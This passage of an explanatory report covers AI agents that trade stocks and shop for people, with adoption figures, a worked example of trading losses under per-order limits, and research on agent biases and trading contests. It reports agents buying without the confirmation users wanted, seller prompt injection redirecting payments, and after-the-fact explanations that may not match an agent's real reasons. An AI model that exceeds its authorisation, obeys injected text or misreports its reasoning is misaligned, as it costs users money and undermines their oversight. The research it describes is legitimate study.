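| Public | Once, for the whole workflow | The accounts and amounts in the workflow |
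| Webull, hosted service | Before each order, in Webull's app or desktop program | The accounts the customer selects, after confirmation |
| eToro | When setting up the portfolio and its key | A separate portfolio |

### Why a limit per order does not limit total loss

Robinhood lets customers limit how much an agent trades at a time, according to Roberts, and Webull's software caps each order. These caps help catch an order with an extra zero but do little to restrain an agent that trades too often.

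Take a $5,000 account with a limit of $500 per order. The agent buys ten shares at $50.00 and soon sells them at $49.95. The market price has not moved, but at any moment buyers offer slightly less than sellers ask, so the agent loses 50 cents, or 0.1% of the $500. This cost remains even when the broker charges no commission. A purchase and the sale that reverses it make one round trip, and an agent that makes forty of them in a day loses:

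40 × $500 × 0.1% = $20

That is 0.4% of the account, and none of the 80 orders would break the limit. They would come about five minutes apart, much slower than the automations Robinhood's employees could create. The customer would get a notification for every trade, but each would show a small, permitted order.

If the agent's gains and losses from guessing prices cancel out, it loses only the trading costs, about $420 in a month of 21 trading days. After 225 trading days, nearly eleven months, it has lost $4,500 and has $500 left. A broker's rules on frequent trading might stop it sooner. The $500 limit never would, because the loss is the number of round trips multiplied by the order size and the cost rate, and the limit controls only the order size.

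The agent could also put the whole account into one stock through ten $500 orders. If the price then fell by 20%, the account would lose $1,000, again without any order exceeding the limit. Sample prompts can also leave the total uncapped. Under one in Public's guide, the agent invests another $5,000 in Nvidia whenever the stock drops 3% during the day, so four such drops would use $20,000 unless the AI's follow-up questions led to a cap on the total. Another prompt in the guide caps investment at $2,000 a quarter.

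Even with a daily loss limit, an agent can keep losing money slowly. An agent that must stop after losing $100 in a day could still lose $20 every day. A cap of ten round trips a day would reduce the daily loss to $5. Alternatively, a rule to stop when the account fell to $4,500 would end the trading after 25 days at $20 a day.

The dedicated account limits the total loss to $5,000 as long as the agent cannot borrow. The agreement for Robinhood's employees allowed margin accounts, in which a customer trades partly with borrowed money and can lose more than they put in.

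### How this differs from institutional algorithms and robo-advisers

Banks and investment funds have let software trade unattended for decades. Their researchers and programmers usually write the strategy as code, test it on past prices and monitor it while it runs. The software often sells a large holding in small pieces through the day to avoid pushing the price down too far. Colleagues can read the code, although machine-learning models may be hard for anyone to interpret. A rule can also be readable but bad, such as the one that had an algorithm sell without regard to price in the 2010 flash crash.

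The fastest trading programs react in millionths of a second, too quickly for a person to approve each order. A language model usually takes seconds or longer to read its data and answer. A person could often check a retail agent's order without losing much, and the main reason to skip approval is that the customer is busy or asleep.

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses software to manage a customer's investments. It typically asks about the customer's goals and tolerance for risk, chooses a mix of funds, and trades when the mix drifts too far from its target. The firm designs the strategy and usually trades infrequently. Robinhood offers managed portfolios through a subsidiary registered with the SEC as an investment adviser, but it classes the agentic account as "self-directed". On paper, the customer makes the investment decisions, even if the customer wrote one sentence and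 the model chose every stock.

| System | Who writes the strategy | Who can inspect it beforehand | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional algorithm | The firm's staff | The firm's staff, if the model is interpretable | From millionths of a second to hours |
| Robo-adviser | The firm that runs it | The firm; the customer sees the mix of funds | Usually days or weeks between trades |
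| Approved workflow, as at Public | The customer and an AI model together | The customer | When its conditions are met |
| Agent that decides as it goes | The customer in outline, the AI model in detail | Nobody, beyond the instruction | Seconds or minutes per decision |

SoFi, another US financial company, offers a service called Composer that uses AI to help customers write a strategy and test it on past prices, according to Finder. The AI does not make live decisions, because Composer trades by the fixed rules the customer chose. The strategy can still lose money, but the customer can see in advance which conditions will trigger a trade.

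An agent that decides as it goes may place different orders on different days under the same instruction, even in similar markets. The agent that Robinhood's employees tested also kept a memory of past conversations and holdings, which influenced its later trades. Employees could ask to see that memory and correct it. A customer can also ask an agent why it bought a stock, but the model writes the explanation only then, and it may not match what led to the order.

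## Are these systems still prototypes?

Most of these systems are not prototypes. Banks' trading algorithms and devices that reorder supplies have been ordinary products for years. AI agents that trade for retail customers are roughly at the public beta stage. Shopping agents range from limited tests to full public releases, and OpenAI has withdrawn one well-known service.

News coverage can make the technology sound less advanced than it is. In early July 2026, *Robinhood's CEO says AI will trade stocks as well as humans* (Tolomia, 2026) described Robinhood's trading and credit card tools as "now being tested". By then, its customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents. A company can test a service on tens of thousands of customers, so readers can't tell much from the word "tested" about how far the service has come.

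### What makes something a prototype

Four things help show whether a system is a prototype, a public beta or an established product: who can use it, whose money it spends, how widely it is used, and what support users get when it fails. A prototype is open only to its makers and the people they invite, and the makers can change or drop it without notice. A public beta lets ordinary customers spend their own money but still lacks basic functions. An established product is routinely available, many people or firms depend on it, and there is a known way to deal with failures.

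A system can trade with real money and still be a prototype. In its agreement for employees testing its in-app agent, Robinhood gave the agent "Pre-Production Status" and warned of bugs and unpredictable behaviour. The employees kept any gains and bore any losses under a clause headed "Real Account, Real Money". That version was a prototype because Robinhood let only employees and authorised testers use it. It stopped being one when customers got access in the autumn, even if most of the code stayed the same.

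| System | Who can use it, and whose money it spends | Scale | Support | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional trading algorithms | Banks, funds and trading firms, with their own or clients' money | A large part of all share trading | The firm's own staff, with regulators supervising | Established |
| Self-ordering devices | Anyone who buys one, with the household's money | Unclear | The shop's usual order settings and returns | Established |
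| Retail trading agents | Eligible customers of several brokers, with their own money | Over $250 million at Robinhood | Help with the account, but little with the agent's decisions | Public beta |
| Shopping agents | Depends on the service; the customer's money | Mostly traffic figures | Returns through the shop; less clear for the agent's mistakes | From limited test to public release |

This test measures availability and not quality. A system can be established and still make bad purchases.

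### Institutional algorithms and self-ordering devices

Unattended trading by software is long established. Trading algorithms were in use by the crash of 1987, and high-frequency trading alone made up around half of US share trading, according to estimates from the 2010s. A new strategy that a bank is still testing, perhaps one that uses a language model, can be a prototype.

Self-ordering devices are newer than trading algorithms and do a much simpler job. Amazon's reordering service for them was still running in 2026, ten years after the release of a Brita pitcher that orders its own filters. Few households may use the service, since a company can keep a small one running for years. The devices can still be considered established because of their age and because anyone can buy one.

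### Robinhood's trading agents

Robinhood has released more figures about its customers' agents than most companies in this field, but it has counted something different each time.

| When | What Robinhood counted | Figure | Compared with the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Accounts opened for agents | Over 70,000 | One for every 400 or so of its 27.7 million customers |
| Second-quarter results call | People | Over 100,000 | About 0.4% of customers |
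| 27 October 2026 | Money in agent accounts | Over $250 million | About 0.06% of the money on the platform |

The July figures come from The Information, a technology news site. The October figure comes from Robinhood's third-quarter results call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) published as a Chinese transcript. On the call, Robinhood put the total on its platform at nearly $400 billion. Pawar (2026), in *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*, gives a more exact $396 billion for 30 September, along with 28.7 million funded customers. The share in agent accounts is therefore:

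$250 million ÷ $396 billion ≈ 0.063%

That is about 63 cents of every $1,000.

These figures show roughly how much people entrust to an agent. If the 100,000 people from the second-quarter call held the whole $250 million, they would have an average of about $2,500 each, or less if more people had joined by October. The average across all Robinhood customers is about $13,800. The figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they are in different units (accounts, people and dollars).

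Sums of that size fit what Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information in July. He said customers were mostly using the accounts to experiment and had not replaced their main accounts. Some appeared to use their agents mainly for research rather than trading, while others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting agents against each other. This may have changed by October, after Robinhood put agents in its own app.

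Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages a customer's portfolio for a fee, had attracted more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion by late April 2026, over six times the amount in agent accounts in October. The comparison slightly favors the automated service, because Robinhood had launched it the year before. Still, Robinhood's customers had much more money in a service where the firm designs the strategy than in one where the customer's agent does.

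Chief executive Vlad Tenev emphasised on the October call that agent accounts start empty, so customers must choose to move money into them. That makes the $250 million better evidence of interest than a count of accounts, which may include some that people opened and forgot. Tenev also said that growth in use and trading was accelerating, but gave no numbers for either in the opening remarks. Robinhood had a reason to highlight new products that day, since its cryptocurrency revenue had fallen 55% in the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026).

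The service has grown since May. At launch, Robinhood promised options, crypto and other assets "as we move out of beta". It added options within weeks. Later, Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reported that crypto was becoming available to "eligible users".

It was also hard to set up at first. A customer had to connect an outside AI application and open the account on a desktop computer. Connecting some applications meant typing a command into a terminal. Fatehpuria told Fortune at the launch that Robinhood wanted to learn from early adopters in "a nascent phase". The in-app agents remove most of that work, though Tenev still called their features early-stage in October.

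Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, its product page for the agents, describes agentic trading as "a new type of brokerage product". It warns that an agent's strategy may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, and that Robinhood does not supervise or audit outside agents. Robinhood therefore offers little support for the agent's decisions, and continuous trading was still "coming soon" for in-app agents at the end of October. By the four-part test, the product is a public beta, whether or not Robinhood still calls it one. It stopped being a prototype on 27 May, when outside customers began trading with their own money.

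Public, Webull and eToro also let customers trade through AI, but Robinhood's figures don't cover them. Robinhood's customers may also not be typical, because the company tries to attract active traders.

### Shopping agents

Shopping agents have had a less steady start. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 and withdrew it about six months later, which shows that a large company can launch a shopping service to the public without having a lasting product. Customers had to approve each order, so the withdrawal is not evidence that people reject unattended purchases.

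Meta's Muse agent, released in September 2026, does more on its own. Users give it card numbers and home addresses so that it can book flights or make dinner reservations, according to *Personalized AI Agents Are Taking Over Commerce* (Mousicos, 2026). Within about a month, Muse made an average of 72% of the daily AI agent requests in data from HUMAN, a security company. Muse is well past the prototype stage, because the public can use it to spend real money. But it has little track record and cannot buy from every shop. Amazon, for example, blocks it, while Walmart encourages agents to visit.

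Google and Amazon both launched buying features in November 2025. Google's, which was open to US shoppers, tracked an item's price and offered to buy it when the price fell far enough, but the shopper still had to confirm the order. Amazon's, part of its shopping assistant Rufus, could buy an item automatically once it reached the customer's target price. Both companies advertised an AI that buys things for people, but only Amazon's feature could buy on authorisation given in advance.

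Amazon also began testing a feature called Buy for Me with some of its US customers in April 2025. It ordered products from other companies' websites after the customer confirmed the details in Amazon's app. The feature was in limited testing at that point, but it placed real orders for real customers.

Fewer people can use Robinhood's card for agents than its trading service. At launch, customers needed a Robinhood Gold credit card to get one, and Robinhood said on the October call that its banking and credit products were still on limited release. Fortune called Robinhood the first big retail brand to let its users have agents shop with a credit card, although the payment firms Stripe and Ramp already had virtual cards for agents. The $250 million in agent accounts is for trading, so it doesn't measure how much agents spend with the card.

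Trading agents are further along than shopping agents, even though a bad trade can cost far more than a bad grocery order. One likely reason is that a broker runs the account, checks the order and sends it to the market, so it can open the whole process to agents by itself. A shopping agent depends on thousands of shops, any of which can change its website or block the agent.

### Would people let an agent pay?

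Surveys suggest that many people want help choosing a product but are less willing to let an agent pay for it. In the PYMNTS survey, only 37% of consumers would let an agent authorise payments. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in European research published in November, people appeared comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money.

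PYMNTS is a trade publisher that works with payments companies, many of which would profit from agents that make payments. A sponsor or publisher with that interest would probably prefer a number higher than 37%, which makes the result somewhat more believable.

The wording of the question matters more. "Authorise payments" could mean paying after the customer has approved the basket, or spending up to a monthly limit without asking. Someone might let a water pitcher order $6 filters but refuse to let an agent book a $600 flight. Either answer to a yes-or-no question would only partly describe that person's view.

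Saying in a survey that you would use such a system is also very different from using one. The 100,000 people Robinhood reported were about 0.4% of its customers. That figure doesn't contradict the survey's 37%, because it covers a different group of people and measures trading rather than shopping. But the 37% is not a forecast of how many people will soon let an algorithm pay with their cards.

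### Why traffic and accounts do not count orders

None of these figures measures how often software buys or trades without a person approving the order.

Traffic is especially misleading because it counts requests to a website, such as page loads, whether or not the agent buys anything. An agent that looks at 200 tents and buys nothing produces 40 times as much traffic as one that reorders a water filter in five requests. According to Mousicos, 84% of the agent requests in HUMAN's data went to product and search pages, where people compare products. Muse's 72% is also a share of requests from AI agents only, so it could be large even if agents made up a tiny part of all shopping.

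An agent that reaches the checkout may still stop and wait for the customer's approval. An order that the customer approved in a chat can look the same to the shop as one that nobody saw.

Account counts have a similar problem. Suppose that, of 1,000 agent accounts, 600 only do research, 390 ask for approval and place one trade a week each, and ten trade without approval 50 times a day each. In a five-day week, those ten accounts would place 2,500 of the 2,890 trades, so 1% of the accounts would make about 87% of the trades, all unapproved. If their owners turned approvals on, the unapproved share would drop to zero, but Robinhood would still report 1,000 accounts.

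The amount of money in the accounts is also a poor measure, because it doesn't show how much an agent trades. With $5,000, an agent can hold one stock for a year or, as in the earlier example, place eighty $500 orders in a day, for a total of $40,000.

The public figures don't show what share of orders are placed without per-order approval, how often agents make mistakes, how much their users lose or how many orders end in a dispute. Some of this would be fairly easy for companies to publish. Robinhood's in-app agents have an approvals setting, so the company should be able to count the trades placed with that setting off. It also shows customers the profit or loss in each agent account and could publish the total.

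Approvals are harder to count for outside agents, because a customer may approve a trade in a conversation that the broker never sees. Mistakes are even harder to count, because a customer who returns the wrong flour to a shop may not mention that an agent chose it. To know whether the agent made a mistake, someone would have to compare the order with the original instruction, which a different company often holds.

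## How well do agents buy for the people they serve?

In experiments, shopping agents nearly always follow a simple instruction, such as a price limit on one product. They do worse when the instruction leaves them a choice. A better position on the page can sway an agent as much as a large discount does, and many models buy things that the customer would have wanted to check first. Sellers can exploit these habits, although the better models resist the cruder tricks.

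Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a stapler for no more than $15. If the agent spends $20, it has failed to follow the instruction. If it spends $14 on a stapler that another listing offers for $12, it has followed the instruction but chosen badly. It may have been careless, or the seller may have written the listing to manipulate AI agents. The customer overpays by $2 either way, but the agent needs better judgement if it was careless and protection from the seller if it was manipulated.

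### How researchers know what the user wanted

Mistakes are easiest to identify when a task has only one sensible answer. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. In some tests the listings were identical except that one was cheaper, so choosing any other was a mistake.

Nobody can say which ordinary toothpaste the user would have liked best, so the researchers asked the agents for a good choice for a typical person. Over thousands of trials, they randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. If an agent buys a toothpaste more often when it is in the top row, the position must be the cause, because the toothpaste is the same. This method shows what influences an agent's choice, but not which toothpaste it should have bought.

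Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, invented the customers as well. In their simulated market, built at Microsoft, AI agents for up to 100 customers dealt with AI agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. Each purchase got a score:

utility = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants flautas and live music, and flautas cost $11 on average. A $9 plate at a restaurant with live music scores $22 − $9 = $13, while an $8 plate at a restaurant without it scores $0 − $8 = −$8. The score therefore treats a good dinner without music as worthless, which few real diners would do.

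Other researchers asked people what they wanted. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week, and then surveyed them. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) had fifteen people play the customer in 270 cases involving clothes or hotels and choose, for each case, whether the agent should buy automatically, check with them first or not buy. These answers are closer to what real customers want, but Anthropic's volunteers probably trust AI more than most people do, and the fifteen raters were not spending their own money.

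### Price limits

Agents almost always obey a price limit on a single product. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a fitness watch under $25 or toilet paper under $10, six of the seven models never failed, and the seventh, Claude Sonnet 3.5, failed 4% of the time. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on products that cost 20% more than the stated limit. The agents bought them in 0.4% of cases.

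Price hardly mattered as long as it was below the limit. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the sixteen models bought an otherwise suitable product 91% to 99% of the time, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit. If a customer sets a $50 limit for a shirt, an agent is about as likely to buy one for $45 as one for $6. Customers who expect to pay much less than their limit should probably say so.

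Filling a basket with several products is harder for agents than buying one. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) covers 291 tasks in which an agent has to fill a basket within a budget and use coupons. Across 22 agent set-ups, 85% of baskets stayed within the limit when the customer set a maximum price, but only 49% came close enough to the target when the customer asked to spend "around" an amount. Agents often spent too little, apparently because they read "around $50" as "at most $50". Underspending matters more when the customer wants a $50 gift than when they want groceries.

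Agents can also become less strict about a budget during a conversation. In a test from *TurnFlow* (2026), a simulated user with a $750 budget discussed three cameras, of which only a $679 Canon was affordable. An OpenAI model recommended the Canon. A Google model was leaning towards it too, but recommended a used or refurbished $899 Fujifilm after the user mentioned a friend's praise for its colours, although nobody had given a used or refurbished price. This example comes from one conversation with each model and concerns advice rather than a purchase, so it doesn't show how often such lapses happen.

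Sometimes an agent can't buy well because the seller's site leaves out information it needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that reads everything on a resort's rate page and still cannot tell whether a three-night stay fits the budget. In that case, a better model could help only by declining to book.

### Buying when the customer would rather be asked

An agent can stay under the limit and still exceed its authorisation. Shimizu and colleagues included cases where the product suited the customer, the information was complete, the price was normal and the shop accepted returns. Even then, 37 of 63 judgements were against letting the agent buy automatically. Most of those 37 were in favour of having it confirm first.

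The models bought much more freely. In cases where the rater had not allowed an automatic purchase, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought anyway 39% of the time, GPT-5.5 51%, and the two worst models 87%. They often did so on weak evidence. For example, a customer might worry about narrow shoes, and the listing might not mention the width. In 60% of these weak-evidence purchases, the model had correctly marked the evidence as missing or conflicting but bought anyway.

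The instructions in this experiment encouraged buying by stating that the user did not want unnecessary interruptions and that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. When the user instead told the agent to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, every model refrained from buying in nearly all the weak-evidence cases. The high rates therefore reflect how agents interpret a broad standing authorisation, not a fixed property of the models. A customer can lower them a lot with one cautious sentence, though the agent will then ask more questions.

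No single setting would suit everybody, because the raters agreed only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement, but random answers would not be as predictable as these were. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers typically predicted about 79% of that person's other answers about automatic purchases. However, what the program learned about someone's clothes shopping did not carry over to their hotel bookings.

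### Price, position and the first offer

Allouah and colleagues' tests with near-identical listings show how quickly models improved at easy choices.

| Model | Misses a 1% discount | Misses a 10% discount | Misses a rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
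| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In some failures the model misread the page. In others it identified the better offer but rejected it, sometimes because it favored the "standard" price or dismissed the lower one as a display error. A wary shopper might also doubt a 90% discount, but there is little reason to doubt a discount of 1%.

When the products really differed, their position on the page had a strong effect. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a purchase, and converted the result into money:

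price multiplier = exp(effect of the feature ÷ sensitivity to price)

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, a toothpaste that costs $10 in the bottom row would sell equally well at about $21 in the top row. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top had an effect of 1.224, and the model's sensitivity to price was 1.623. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.754, so the equivalent price multiplier is exp(0.754), or about 2.13. The next table gives the price change that would cancel out each feature.

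| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest of these figures are extrapolations, because few prices in the trials changed that much. Their rough size is still striking, since moving a product up a row does nothing for the buyer. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped two of the three models. The effect also persisted when the agents read a plain text list, as they might through a checkout interface. Telling them that the customer was price-sensitive worked better, though the effect of position did not disappear. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 10% price cut then raised the odds of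 a purchase by 81%, compared with about 20% without that information.

The models in both tables are now out of date, but newer ones show similar biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster on the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports position effects that differ between models, and shows results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave models a choice of software tools rather than consumer products. When two tools had neutral descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first about 97% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second about 80% of the time. A shop therefore can't correct for the bias by reordering its page, because a change that offsets one model's bias will reinforce another's.

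Agents in Microsoft's simulated market showed a similar bias toward the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which was the most open to later offers, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13% in one market. Bansal and colleagues point out that, with such agents, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better price.

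More choice also made the agents' purchases worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. This weakens the argument that shopping agents help by comparing more offers than a person could. When the system gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result, so these two models could choose well from a short list but could not put one together themselves.

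Repeating the market experiment with the models of late 2026 would be useful. The nearest recent evidence is on anchoring, the tendency for a figure seen early to pull later judgements towards it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured anchoring effects of 9.6 points for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that newer models still give too much weight to what they see first, although anchoring is not the same as taking the first offer.

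### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In Anthropic's employee market, agents running a better model got better prices, and the employees whose agents ran a weaker one did not seem to notice. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

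Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of these runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical purchase. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

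Employees still rated the deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference either.

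Customers' satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent bought well, because someone who pays $14 has no reason to complain if they never learn that a better agent would have paid $12. This small market among colleagues had no professional sellers, who might widen the price gap between better and worse agents.

### Sellers who write for agents

A seller can influence an agent without lying. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite product titles to appeal to AI buyers, using only true features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but some had large effects. One mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points of market share when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but only about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4. Only one seller rewrote its title in each test, and the gains might shrink if every seller did.

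In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed a model two closely matched products, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a claim to be a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on $130 headphones. A recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8%, but the same sentence on a coffee machine was worth only 1.9%, so its effect depended on whether the experts were relevant. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%.

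Other models responded differently. The expert recommendation was worth 1.6% to the Claude Sonnet model in the study, partly because that model reacted strongly to price. GPT-4o is also old by now, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the method would work on any of them.

An agent that pays more for a best-seller isn't necessarily making a mistake, since popular headphones may well be better, but a false claim could work equally well if the agent doesn't check it. *Advertising to Agents* found that models gave no extra weight to claims they could have checked. In one of its experiments, all five models chose products described in sales language more often than those described plainly. A "Sponsored" label reduced that advantage by 26 to 29 percentage points in the three models with published figures.

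Stronger models resisted outright manipulation better than weaker ones. Bansal and colleagues tested fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors and two strengths of prompt injection. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but a restaurant using the stronger injection received an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment. The attacks were fixed, so a seller who kept trying new wording against one model might do better.

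Agents can also be talked into bad deals. When Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small office shop in 2025, employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to the company's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job. The shop became profitable in a second phase with stronger models and better tools, but people could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Claude was the seller, but a buying agent that negotiates in conversation has to resist the same kind of pressure.

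### When one model shops for many people

A change to one model can change what many buyers choose at once. While Allouah and colleagues were working on their study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, so they tested both in the same shop with the same products. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper were different under the new version. A Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share.

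If a million people had bought a watch through that model, a 25-point loss would have moved 250,000 sales to other brands after one update. People change their minds too, but at different times and for different reasons, so many of the changes cancel out. The customers of one model would all switch on the same day, probably without knowing why.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing a product in the top row multiplied its odds of purchase by 1.4 in early August 2025 and by 1.9 in late September. The effect stayed about the same for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

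Sales would probably shift less in real markets than in the mock shop, where the agents had no information about their customers and so no reason to pick different watches. A real agent might take into account that one customer swims and another wants a long battery life. But many people will give an agent only an instruction like "buy toilet paper", and the model's own preference will then determine what it buys.

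### Are people any better?

People also favour products at the top of a page and products with a shop's endorsement. It is unclear whether they do so more or less than agents, because neither Allouah and colleagues nor Buecheler and colleagues ran the same tests on human shoppers. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, a 1% price rise cut agents' purchases by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, similar to earlier estimates for human shoppers.

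Other comparisons suggest that agents imitate people only loosely. *SimGym* (2026) used AI shoppers to predict how changes to a shop's website would affect what real customers put in their baskets. The best set-up, with Gemini 3 Flash, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions in which the best model correctly predicted the customer's next action only 12% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the customers had.

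Agents may resist some sales tactics better than people do. Sellers commonly use low-stock warnings to hurry human shoppers, but these warnings were worth 2% or less to every model that Buecheler and colleagues could assess, and Claude Sonnet tended to avoid products that carried them. But agents can also make mistakes that their owners would not. One agent in Anthropic's market judged its owner's taste perfectly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

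Leaving the final choice to a person does not remove the risk of manipulation if the AI works for the seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. Many more people chose sponsored books when an AI assistant actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. When the researchers then offered a choice between keeping the book and taking $1, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. The experiments therefore did not show that the assistant left people with books they valued less.

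## How well do agents trade, and what happens when many trade at once?

Most trading agents in public tests have earned less than a simple index fund, and many have lost money. One study reports a large profit from an AI model's stock picks, but its figures aren't fully consistent. When many agents trade at once, they may all buy or sell the same stock, especially if they run on the same model and read the same news. Agents trading for individual investors have too little money so far to move the whole market, but they could move the price of a single stock.

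### Contests with live prices

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, six AI models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies under the same instructions for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances on 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489. The other four models had lost between 42% and 59%, and GPT-5 came last. The six models' combined balance fell 30%, from $60,000 to about $42,300.

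Nof1 then ran four contests in trading US technology stocks, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May. Eight models each got $10,000 per contest and traded for two weeks. Overall, they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. One contest involved heavy borrowing, which magnifies losses. Grok 4.20 performed best, in a contest where it received information about its rivals' performance, and it placed only 158 trades. Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions, an average of at least 100 a day.

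Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks that models trade too often, time their trades badly and choose the wrong amounts, and that they need much more software around them to have a chance. Nof1's business is a system for building trading agents, so it would benefit if people believed this. But other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, and the median model made a profit in only two.

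Tests with simulated money are not much more encouraging. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a contest, begun in November 2025, in which agents with $10,000 each traded US stocks every hour. It concludes that a model can explain finance well and still fail to trade profitably. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents traded options, and their typical return was negative in every task. When the researchers stopped showing agents their current holdings, the average worst fall in an account's value roughly tripled.

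*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest record of agents trading their users' money. The researchers built the platforms they studied. On one of them, 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative crypto tokens, for 21 days. The median account lost about half its money, and only 16% made a profit. Every trade cost 2.3%, so an account that put all its money into tokens and sold them again 15 times would lose about half its value even if prices never moved. The result is therefore better evidence of the cost of frequent trading than of how well the agents chose tokens.

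Fees explain less of the losses on the second platform, where agents traded crypto futures, mostly with simulated money. They lost $217,000 in about seven weeks and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. In one week in August, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human retail traders. Barton and colleagues drew that sample from a leaderboard, so it may not represent ordinary traders. The agents often found a profitable position and then held it too long. About 43% of positions gained at least 3% within a day, yet nearly half of those closed at a loss.

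### A test in three different markets

Nobody can rerun a live contest with a newer model, as *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out. A backtest avoids this problem by replaying old prices and news as if they were new. According to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), LiveTradeBench used live prices for 50 days, so its test can't be repeated, while StockBench replayed only the months after the models' training ended, which left a short sample from one market.

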